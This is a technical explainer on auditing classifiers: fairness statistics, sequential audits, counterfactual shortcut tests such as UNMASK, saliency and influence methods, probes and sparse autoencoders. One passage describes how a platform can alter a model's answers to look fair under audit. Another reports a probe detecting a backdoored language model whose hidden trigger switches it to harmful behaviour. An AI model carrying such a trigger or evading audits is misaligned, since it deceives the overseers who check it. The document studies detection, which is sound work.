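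Random queries are also a poor way to find a failure with a rare cause. Suppose a moderation classifier approves any post that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 1 post in 10,000. The chance that none of 3,000 random posts contains it is 0.9999^3000, or 74%. The auditor would need about 30,000 posts for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. An auditor who suspected the phrase could test it with a few posts.

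### Gaps between groups

Now suppose that a classifier is wrong about 10% of the people in one group of 500 and 15% of those in another group of 500. The gap is 5 points, and its standard error, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is

√(0.10 × 0.90/500 + 0.15 × 0.85/500) = 0.021

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 9 points. If the limit is 2 points, these data establish neither compliance nor a violation, so the classifier passes only if the auditor started by presuming compliance.

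Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so 2,000 per group would give a margin of about 2 points. With only 50 people in each subgroup, the margin is 13 points, which would hide all but the most extreme differences.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons on a classifier that treats everyone alike, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Lowering the chance for each comparison to 0.25% brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but real gaps then take more queries to detect. Cen and Alur warn that reusing the same data for several audits also invalidates the usual guarantees.

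An auditor needs the right answers to measure error rates, and the Rotterdam reporters did not have them. Statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that the classifier flags, can be measured without them. Equal opportunity, another common measure, compares the share of actual positives the classifier catches in each group, so it uses only positive cases. If 18% of files are positive, as in the French sample, an auditor would need to check about 2,800 files per group to find 500 positive ones.

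### When to stop asking

An auditor can't work out the ideal number of queries in advance. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on testing privacy guarantees, points out that the number depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows before the test.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose weighing the evidence after every query. Their procedure looks for the pair of group rates that best fits the data among all pairs that exceed the limit δ, and does the same among all pairs that respect it. It then compares how probable the data are under each:

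Λ = ln(highest likelihood with a gap above δ / highest likelihood with a gap of δ or less)

The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises above an upper boundary and compliance if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise they send another query, until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 50 of 500 people in one group and 75 of 500 in the other, and δ is 2 points. The best-fitting rates are 10% and 15% if the gap is allowed to exceed δ, and 11.4% and 13.4% if it is not. The data are 2.8 times as probable under the first pair, so Λ is 1.04. This is below ln 19, or 2.94, a classical boundary for error rates of 5%, so the auditor should continue testing. If the observed rates stayed the same, Λ would reach the boundary at about 1,400 people per group. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat such boundaries as working thresholds and do not claim that they guarantee exact error rates.

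The number of queries an audit needs depends mainly on how far the gap is from the limit. If the true gap were 2.5 points, it would exceed the limit by half a point instead of three points, and the auditor would need roughly 36 times as many people. In the experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, audits of classifiers near the limit often ended without a verdict. Testing for equal opportunity took more queries than testing for statistical parity, partly because fewer cases were available.

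Seeing the classifier's scores as well as its decisions sometimes shortened these audits considerably, but helped little near the limit. Auditing average scores also tests a different property from auditing decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 40%, while half of the other group scores 10% and half scores 70%. Both groups average 40%, but with a cut-off at 50% the classifier flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

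Auditors can also save queries by choosing them more carefully. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses stand-in models that match the classifier's answers so far to within a set tolerance. Each new answer rules out some stand-ins, which narrows the range of possible values for the fairness measure. Operators also have reason to limit queries, because someone with enough answers could copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) therefore recommends queries that are informative about the audited property but reveal as little as possible about the rest of the model.

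### Changing one property at a time

A gap between groups does not show which criteria cause it. In counterfactual testing, the auditor submits a case twice, changing only one property. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, any difference in output must come from that change. The résumé experiment and the sex swap in Rotterdam both used this design.

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same classifier. CAF removed sex from the inputs of its newest model, so changing a person's recorded sex would not change their score. The model could still flag men and women at different rates if its other inputs differ between the two groups.

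Testing in pairs also takes fewer queries, because it compares each case with itself, so the differences between people cancel out. If an auditor swaps a property in 500 files, and 25 decisions change from "clear" to "flag" while none change the other way, the effect is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The margin would be about twice as large for two separate groups of 500 with a similar gap.

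In a table of welfare data, the tester makes the swap by changing the entry in one column. Sentences have no columns, so the tester has to decide which properties to examine and rewrite the text for each.

### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both jobs for classifiers of text. Their main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The procedure has five steps:

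1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line checks whether the second sentence contains "not", "never" or a similar word. This produced 625 candidates. After another language model, Qwen3-32B, had checked the code and the program had merged near-duplicates, 172 remained.
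2. The program runs every pattern on the labelled examples and tests whether it predicts a label. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would come out positive by chance at the 5% level. The program corrects for this, then repeats the successful tests on a separate 30% of the data. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns after removing overlapping ones.
3. For each pattern, the program looks at training examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it predicts. If the classifier still chooses the predicted label unusually often, the pattern goes forward. All ten did, for both models.
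4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern with as little change as possible while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again.
5. The program compares the classifier's probability for the predicted label before and after the edit. It confirms a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

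The sentences "The hotel was full all week" and "The hotel did not have any guests" contradict each other. Replacing the second with "The hotel stood empty" removes the negation but keeps the contradiction. If the classifier's probability for "contradiction" drops from 95% to 80%, the shift is −15 percentage points.

The procedure confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The results were the same for all three training runs of each model. The table lists five of the patterns, with the shifts for BERT. The odds ratio is the factor by which a pattern raises the odds of its label in the data.

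| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
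| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with its label in the data, yet it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 original examples, and the average shift was almost as large as the one for negation. If the real effect were as large as the measured one, a test of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the low power but consider the result consistent with a model that ignores the pattern, though it is also consistent with a model that uses it.

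The nine confirmed patterns overlap. Three measure shared words in slightly different ways, and five involve negation or absolute words. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o was told to remove them all together. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, each shift is therefore an upper limit on what its pattern contributes alone.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how much a model relies on a pattern. BERT and RoBERTa both failed the check for shared words. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on this shortcut. In one group of pairs, the two sentences use the same words but the first does not imply the second. BERT was right on about 10% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 81%.

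### Film reviews and abusive comments

UNMASK examined a BERT classifier that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. In each of two collections of reviews, it found ten patterns, such as the presence of "terrible" or "superb", but confirmed none of them. Only five patterns in one collection and eight in the other appeared in enough examples to test, and removing them shifted the average probability by 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. They used a single training run.

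They also suggest that the classifier has learned to ignore these words, but the evidence does not show this. An edited version of a negative review must still be negative, so it has to express the same opinion in other words. A small shift shows that the classifier does not need the word "terrible", but it may still use the word when it is there.

The procedure gave more worrying results for classifiers that detect abusive online comments. Six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and UNMASK found them without data on which groups each comment mentioned. It missed two of the dataset's eight annotated identities, "male" and "female". When GPT-4o removed the patterns, the probability of "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 points for BERT, and all ten patterns passed for both models. Nine passed for BERT in a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time. The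 largest shift came from insults such as "idiot", but these are arguably part of what makes a comment abusive, so whether they count as a shortcut is a matter of judgement.

### What an outside auditor would need

Every step before the final measurement uses the training data. GPT-4o reads training examples to propose patterns, the program uses the labels to screen them, and the edits start from training examples. The final measurement requires only the edited pairs and the classifier's scores, so grey-box access is enough. An auditor without the training data could use similar labelled examples from elsewhere, but might miss a shortcut that exists only in the original data. Cost is less of an obstacle, as one full run on the sentence-pair task cost under ten dollars in language-model fees.

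The search also depends on which patterns GPT-4o proposes and on whether a line of code can express them. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the search cannot detect a bias toward a topic or a writing style. On one part of a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the screening. They could not tell whether the data contained no surface patterns or only patterns that their code could not describe. Even the simple pattern for negation has gaps, since its list of 21 words omits "nobody" and "cannot".

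This is a general limit of counterfactual testing, because an auditor has to think of a property before changing it. If a classifier has few inputs, an auditor can try them all. Rotterdam's model had 315 variables, which is manageable one at a time, but this approach can miss a criterion that matters only in combination with another. Testing combinations would mean covering 49,455 pairs of variables and over five million groups of three.

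Edits can also change more than the tester intended. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of 50 for the sentence pairs. In some of the failures, the edit had softened a sentence, for example by turning "never" into "rarely", so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Similar problems arise with tables. If an auditor changes "woman" to "man" in a record that also lists a maternity payment, the new record describes a person unlike anyone in the training data, and the classifier's output may be weak evidence of how it treats real men.

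### Whether users get the same answers

Everything so far assumes that the classifier gives auditors the same answers it gives everyone else. Cen and Alur count this as an advantage of testing software, because employees can change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, whereas a model's answers reflect how it would behave in practice. But the model's operators can still replace it or alter its answers. A later section covers ways to detect a replaced model.

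*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how an auditor can detect altered answers using only queries. The auditor uses prior knowledge of the task, such as a set of cases with known correct answers. A platform that changes its answers to make two groups look equal will often have to answer some of these cases wrongly. If the classifier does worse on them than it should without such changes, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

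The auditor has to keep this knowledge private. If the platform knows which cases the auditor will use and what the right answers are, it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore warn regulators against relying on public datasets. The same reasoning supports keeping government test sets secret.

Even with private data, small changes are hard to notice. Take the classifier that flags 50 of 500 people in one group and 75 of 500 in the other. The platform can make the groups look equal by changing 25 of the 1,000 answers, which lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 points. To detect this, the auditor has to know quite precisely how accurate the classifier would be without the changes. That is easier for a simple task, on which all good models have similar accuracy. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of up to 5,000 queries in four settings.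 As the number of queries grew, the unfairness that a platform could hide fell to zero in only one setting, where the task was to recognise whether a person in a photograph was smiling.

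## Explaining a trained classifier's decisions

A counterfactual test can only check a property that the auditor has already thought of. A post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training to account for a model's decision, might suggest other properties to test. In a well-known 2016 demonstration, an explanation showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

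In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues point out that the researchers in successes like this often already knew or suspected the shortcut. In several user studies, people struggled to find a model's errors from explanations. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested three families of explanation on classifiers with a planted shortcut that the inspector might not know about.

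### Attributing a decision to parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, a number for its contribution to the score of one class. People usually look at these numbers as a heat map. The simplest version is the input gradient:

aᵢ = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here F(x) is the score for the class and xᵢ is one pixel. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the pneumonia classifier with two inputs, z = 2.94 × tag + 2.20 × patch, the gradient is 2.94 for the tag and 2.20 for the patch on every X-ray, even one without a tag.

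Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline x̄, often an all-black image:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The method gradually turns the baseline into the actual image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. If the baseline is an X-ray with neither tag nor patch, both inputs start at −1. The tag then gets an attribution of 2 × 2.94 = 5.88 on an X-ray with a tag and 0 on one without. The attributions for an image add up to the difference between its score and the baseline's.

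In a deep network, the two methods can disagree. For example, consider the two-unit network from the first section, z = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs set to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is −1, because a small increase in x₁ lowers z. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of 0, because z rises to 1 halfway along the path and then falls back to 0. With a baseline of (0, 1), the attribution is −1. All three numbers are correct, so readers need to know the method and the baseline to interpret a heat map.

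Adebayo and colleagues also tested two variants of the input gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation works backward through the network and discards negative values at every unit. Earlier studies, including the 2018 paper *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, found that methods that discard negative values in this way produce maps that do not depend on the weights in the later layers, so scrambling those weights could ruin the classifier without changing the map.

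### Concepts and training examples

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept that the inspector chooses, such as a hospital tag. The inspector collects images with and without tags, runs them through the network, and records the activations in one layer. They then train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights form a vector v that points from the activations of untagged images toward those of tagged ones. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an image x, is

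S = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the layer's activations and hₖ is the function that turns them into a score for the class. For two neurons with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activations toward "tag" would therefore raise the score. TCAV summarises such sensitivities in a score for the whole class. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept and tested the results for statistical significance, since a single run can produce a misleading direction.

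Influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on one test example:

I(x_t, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

The two ∇ℓ terms are the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, one for the test example and one for the training example. H is a matrix that describes how the slopes change as the weights change. The formula estimates how the loss on the test example would change if the developers retrained the model with the training example counting slightly more. A negative value means the loss would fall, so the training example helps the model with the test example. If the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray nearly all have tags, the classifier is probably using the tag as a criterion.

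The Hessian H has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁷ entries for the BERT model with 340 million weights. Researchers therefore have to approximate it, and their estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate. Adebayo and colleagues instead trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed influence on the linear model. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the influence rankings may miss some of what the network does.

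An inspector normally needs white-box access to compute gradients or activations, and influence functions also require the training data. Inspectors with that access can compute the explanations themselves, which is safer than accepting the operator's, because several studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that explanations are easy to manipulate. The same caution applies to explanations that the law requires an operator to provide.

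### Classifiers with a planted shortcut

An explanation of an ordinary classifier is hard to judge because nobody knows the classifier's true criteria. Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. For the hand X-rays, this class was pre-puberty.

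They then checked whether each model had learned to use the signal. If j is the class with the signal, the spurious score is

P(prediction with the signal = j | prediction without the signal ≠ j)

Suppose a classifier puts 160 hand X-rays into classes other than pre-puberty, and 144 of them switch to pre-puberty when the researchers add the tag. The spurious score is 144/160 = 0.9. The researchers counted models as faulty if they scored above 0.85, and as clean if they scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The experiment therefore compares very strong reliance with almost none and leaves out the moderate reliance an auditor might also meet.

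To compare heat maps, the researchers used an index of visual similarity (SSIM). They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They applied it in three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares a faulty model's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a faulty and a clean model for images without the signal. If they look alike, an inspector who doesn't know the signal has no reason to be suspicious.
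- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a clean and a faulty model for images with the signal. In a variant, the researchers compare the clean model's map with the ideal map. A high value means that the clean model looks as if it relied on the signal.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. The last two columns are for the tag.

| Method | Detection, known tag | Detection, known blur | Cause for concern | False alarm, against the ideal map |
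|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in the faulty models, but none reliably highlighted the blur. The maps of clean models also highlighted the tag considerably. In the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). An inspector who saw a bright tag on a map therefore could not tell whether the classifier used it. Guided backpropagation was the best at detecting a known tag, but its maps also differed least between faulty and clean models. This small difference fits the earlier finding that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the later layers.

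The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, yet by their own scale a value of 0.37 means the two maps are only weakly similar. The difference between the maps may come from the shortcut or from separate training runs. Comparing two clean models would help settle this, but the published results do not include that comparison.

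When the researchers tested for the planted signals directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did not reliably detect the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers instead tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and clean models, so someone who tested only medically sensible concepts would have missed the fault.

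With influence functions, tagged images made up a larger share of the most influential examples when the model was faulty and the test image had a tag. But an inspector has to pick a tagged test image and notice what the results have in common. A standard check, the share of the most influential examples that belong to the test image's true class, is also misleading because it rose for the faulty models.

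### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). They told only one of two randomly assigned groups that the models might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

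| Explanation | Clean model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Clean model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a hint, participants gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with every kind of explanation, compared with 4 in the control. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Influential examples lowered the clean model's rating just as much. With a hint, only participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model.

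About half the participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, so specialist auditors might do better. But expertise would not solve the problem of clean models whose maps highlight the tag. People may also struggle with much simpler explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with linear models of house prices, in which people found it hard to spot the models' mistakes even when they could see the coefficients.

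### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They replaced the human inspector with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a clean model. The explainer divergence score is this second classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

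The researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each planted signal, using simple computer-generated shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers scored it on the other 30 of each kind. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
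|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential examples | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

All of these scores are above chance. For the 3D shapes, the second classifier could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from heat maps of images that lacked the signal and were outside the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could have used.

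They also criticise the earlier study's similarity measures. In their test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the result probably depends on how researchers set up the index. Either way, an auditor should not treat a similarity of 0.8 as good evidence without knowing what a useless explanation would score.

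The two studies are compatible, because one measures what people notice and the other measures what a trained program can extract. Cardozo and colleagues' program learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or clean, and the faulty ones all relied on the same signal. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have such examples. The result shows that a shortcut leaves traces in explanations, but it does not give an inspector with a single suspicious classifier a way to read them.

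### Comparing a classifier with two others

Newer methods replace inspection by eye with statistics over a whole dataset. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, call theirs OSCAR. It tests whether a classifier relies on visual signs of a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex, even if people cannot see those signs. The auditor needs three models:

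- the classifier under audit
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels
- a model that predicts the attribute itself

The program computes a heat map from each model for every test image, divides the images into regions, and ranks the regions by their average attribution. Each model's profile consists of the median rank of each region across all images. If the audited classifier uses signs of sex, its profile should resemble that of the model that predicts sex.

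The two profiles might also be similar for an innocent reason, for example because every model looks at the centre of the image. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the reference model's profile can predict from both of the other profiles and correlates what remains. This partial correlation equals

(r_TS − r_TR × r_SR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_SR²))

where T is the audited classifier, S is the model that predicts sex and R is the reference model. If r_TS is 0.7, r_TR is 0.6 and r_SR is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.4/0.69 = 0.58. Some of the original similarity came from regions that the reference model also uses.

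The researchers tested OSCAR by creating strong correlations in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, 4,975 of the 5,000 images that showed fluid around the lungs came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without fluid came from men. They similarly linked hair colour with gender in photographs of faces, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. They fell as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, and on the photographs of faces they were stable across training runs.

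A simple classifier could predict gender or sex from the last layers of the balanced models almost as well as from those of the biased ones. For one type of network trained on faces, the AUC was 0.97 for the balanced model and 0.98 for the most biased one. A model's internal values can therefore contain information about an attribute that the model does not rely on for its decisions.

Achara and colleagues also used the maps to weaken the regions linked to the attribute and strengthen those linked to the task. For one face classifier, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%, whereas randomly rearranged maps left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 26% to 30% for one type of network and fell from 35% to 33% for another. The maps clearly identified useful regions in the faces, but the evidence is much weaker for chest X-rays,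 where people can't easily see signs of sex and would need such a method most.

OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the reference model. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each. The reliability of the profiles also depends on the accuracy of the heat maps.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

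An average over all images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) use the same three models but calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. They record how much each region contributes to that correlation, then group images with similar patterns.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets with deliberately skewed training data, covering faces, chest X-rays, birds, tissue samples and skin lesions. In one group of face photographs, the classifier misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data. The groups also helped find errors in new images. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test set and used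 these rates to rank the images in the other half. The top 20% of the ranking contained far more than 20% of the errors.

Achara and colleagues covered the highlighted regions to test whether the classifiers used them. This narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 12 points for one chest X-ray model, but widened it by 7 points for one bird model. They call these tests inconclusive, partly because an image with blocks missing is unlike anything in the training data. Changing the networks' internal values instead generally narrowed the gap. They also warn that a region with a high contribution isn't necessarily important, because a region counts toward the correlation if both models rank it lower than expected, as well as if both rank it higher.

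### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

OSCAR and its successor both need a reference model and a named attribute, so neither can find a completely unknown shortcut. For real audits, Achara and colleagues suggest first using other methods to search for groups with many errors, then testing, one at a time, the attributes those methods find.

Some methods do not require a person to name a suspected feature in advance. SpRAy, a 2019 technique, groups similar heat maps so that a person can look through the recurring patterns. ACE divides images into segments and treats similar segments as candidate concepts for TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues examined the segmentation step, it isolated the planted tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

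*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) comes closest to searching for shortcuts without guessing in advance what they are. Its method needs only black-box access to the classifier and no reference model. It divides a recording into pieces a tenth of a second long, silences different combinations of them, and measures how the classifier's output changes. It then keeps the most important tenth of the recording, and six audio-language models describe it. Another language model proposes five recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings per class. The method accepts a concept if at least three of the six sets of descriptions support it.

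The researchers created five possible shortcuts by choosing training recordings in which two sounds occurred together. They tested the classifiers on recordings without the second sound and measured recall, here the average of the shares of target and non-target recordings that the classifier got right. Recall fell significantly in four cases, so they concluded that the classifier had learned the shortcut in those cases.

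| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Birds and wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Cars and male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Dogs and a clock | 79% | 80% | None, and no shortcut learned |

The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts, and a listener could identify the fourth, wind, from the recordings behind "Continuous Sound". None of the accompanying sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them, but this is weak evidence because the corresponding datasets did not contain those sounds. The dog recordings are a better test because they did contain a clock. The method correctly left it out when the classifier had not learned to use it, though this is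 only one case.

The method also produced concepts that the researchers had not planned. For applause, it produced "Crowd Noise", "Beep" and "Explosion". Crowd tags appeared on 21 of the 30 recordings, so the crowd noise was real. The beep was probably music that the program had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was applause that the audio-language models had misidentified.

A person has to interpret such a list, and Bolaños and colleagues leave that to human auditors. Crowd noise could be a shortcut or simply part of what applause sounds like. To check whether the classifier depends on crowd noise, an auditor could compare its answers on applause with and without a crowd, as the researchers did for laughter.

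## Reading internal features, or choosing a model that can be read

An inspector with white-box access can examine a classifier's activations, the values its units take for a given input. The inspector can check whether those values contain information about a hospital tag, then change them and see whether the output changes.

### Present or used

A probe is a small classifier that an inspector trains to predict a property of the input from the activations in one layer. A linear probe has the form

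ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h stands for the activations, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g turns the result into a probability. If the probe can tell which new X-rays have a tag, the layer contains information about the tag.

The classifier may still ignore that information. Suppose a layer has two units. The first, h₁, is +1 if the X-ray shows a cloudy patch and −1 if it does not, and h₂ does the same for the tag. Two classifiers share this layer but differ in the final step:

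first classifier: z = 2.20h₁

second classifier: z = 2.20h₁ + 2.94h₂

A probe would detect the tag perfectly in both classifiers because their activations are identical, but only the second classifier uses the tag. In a real example, Achara and colleagues' balanced face and X-ray models contained almost as much information about sex as the biased ones.

To tell the two classifiers apart, the inspector has to intervene. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe a method called amnesic probing. It removes whatever the probe detected and measures the effect on the output. If w is the direction of the probe's weights, the new activations are

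h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the example, w is (0, 1), so the formula sets h₂ to zero. An X-ray with a tag but no patch has h = (−1, 1). Setting h₂ to zero for this X-ray leaves the first classifier's probability of pneumonia at 10% and lowers the second's from 68% to 10%.

Activation patching inserts information instead of removing it, to test whether the information is enough to change the output rather than whether the output depends on it. The inspector runs the classifier on a tagged X-ray, copies the value of h₂, and inserts it while the classifier processes an X-ray with neither tag nor patch. The second classifier's probability rises from 0.6% to 68%, while the first classifier's stays at 10%.

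A change in output is better evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a third unit, h₃, also detects the tag, and the classifier computes

z = 2.20h₁ + 2.94 × max(h₂, h₃)

If the inspector sets only h₂ to zero on a tagged X-ray, the output does not change, because h₃ is still 1. The experiment therefore does not reveal that the classifier uses the tag. Removal can also affect more than the tag. Tags and patches often occur together in the training data, so the probe's direction may partly point toward the patch, and removing that direction would then lower the score by removing information about the patch.

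A probe can also succeed when the layer doesn't represent the property in any useful sense. A standard safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If a probe identifies the tag with 95% accuracy but also reaches 90% on random labels, most of its success comes from its capacity to fit patterns. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the simplest probe that works, since a complex one may itself compute the property.

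None of this matters much if the inspector only wants a warning of harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model with a hidden trigger that switched it to harmful behaviour. A linear probe detected the switch with an AUC above 0.99, even though the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### Splitting activations into features

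An inspector has to name a property before training a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder instead searches the activations for recurring features without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time:

c = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

The list c says how strongly each feature is present, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function f sets most entries of c to zero. Training minimises

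L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the entries of c, so it favours explanations with few features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The triangle from the first section, where three features share two neurons, shows why the second term is necessary. The directions are (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). If the activations are (1, 0), the code c = (1, 0, 0) rebuilds them perfectly, but so does c = (2, 1, 1), because the second and third features cancel part of the first. The penalty is λ for the first code and 4λ for the second, so training pushes the model toward the first code, which uses only one feature.

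The penalty also makes every feature look weaker than it is. If a single active feature has true strength 1 and estimated strength c, the loss is (1 − c)² + λc, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is lowest at c = 1 − λ/2. Newer versions avoid this by allowing a fixed number of active features instead of penalising their size.

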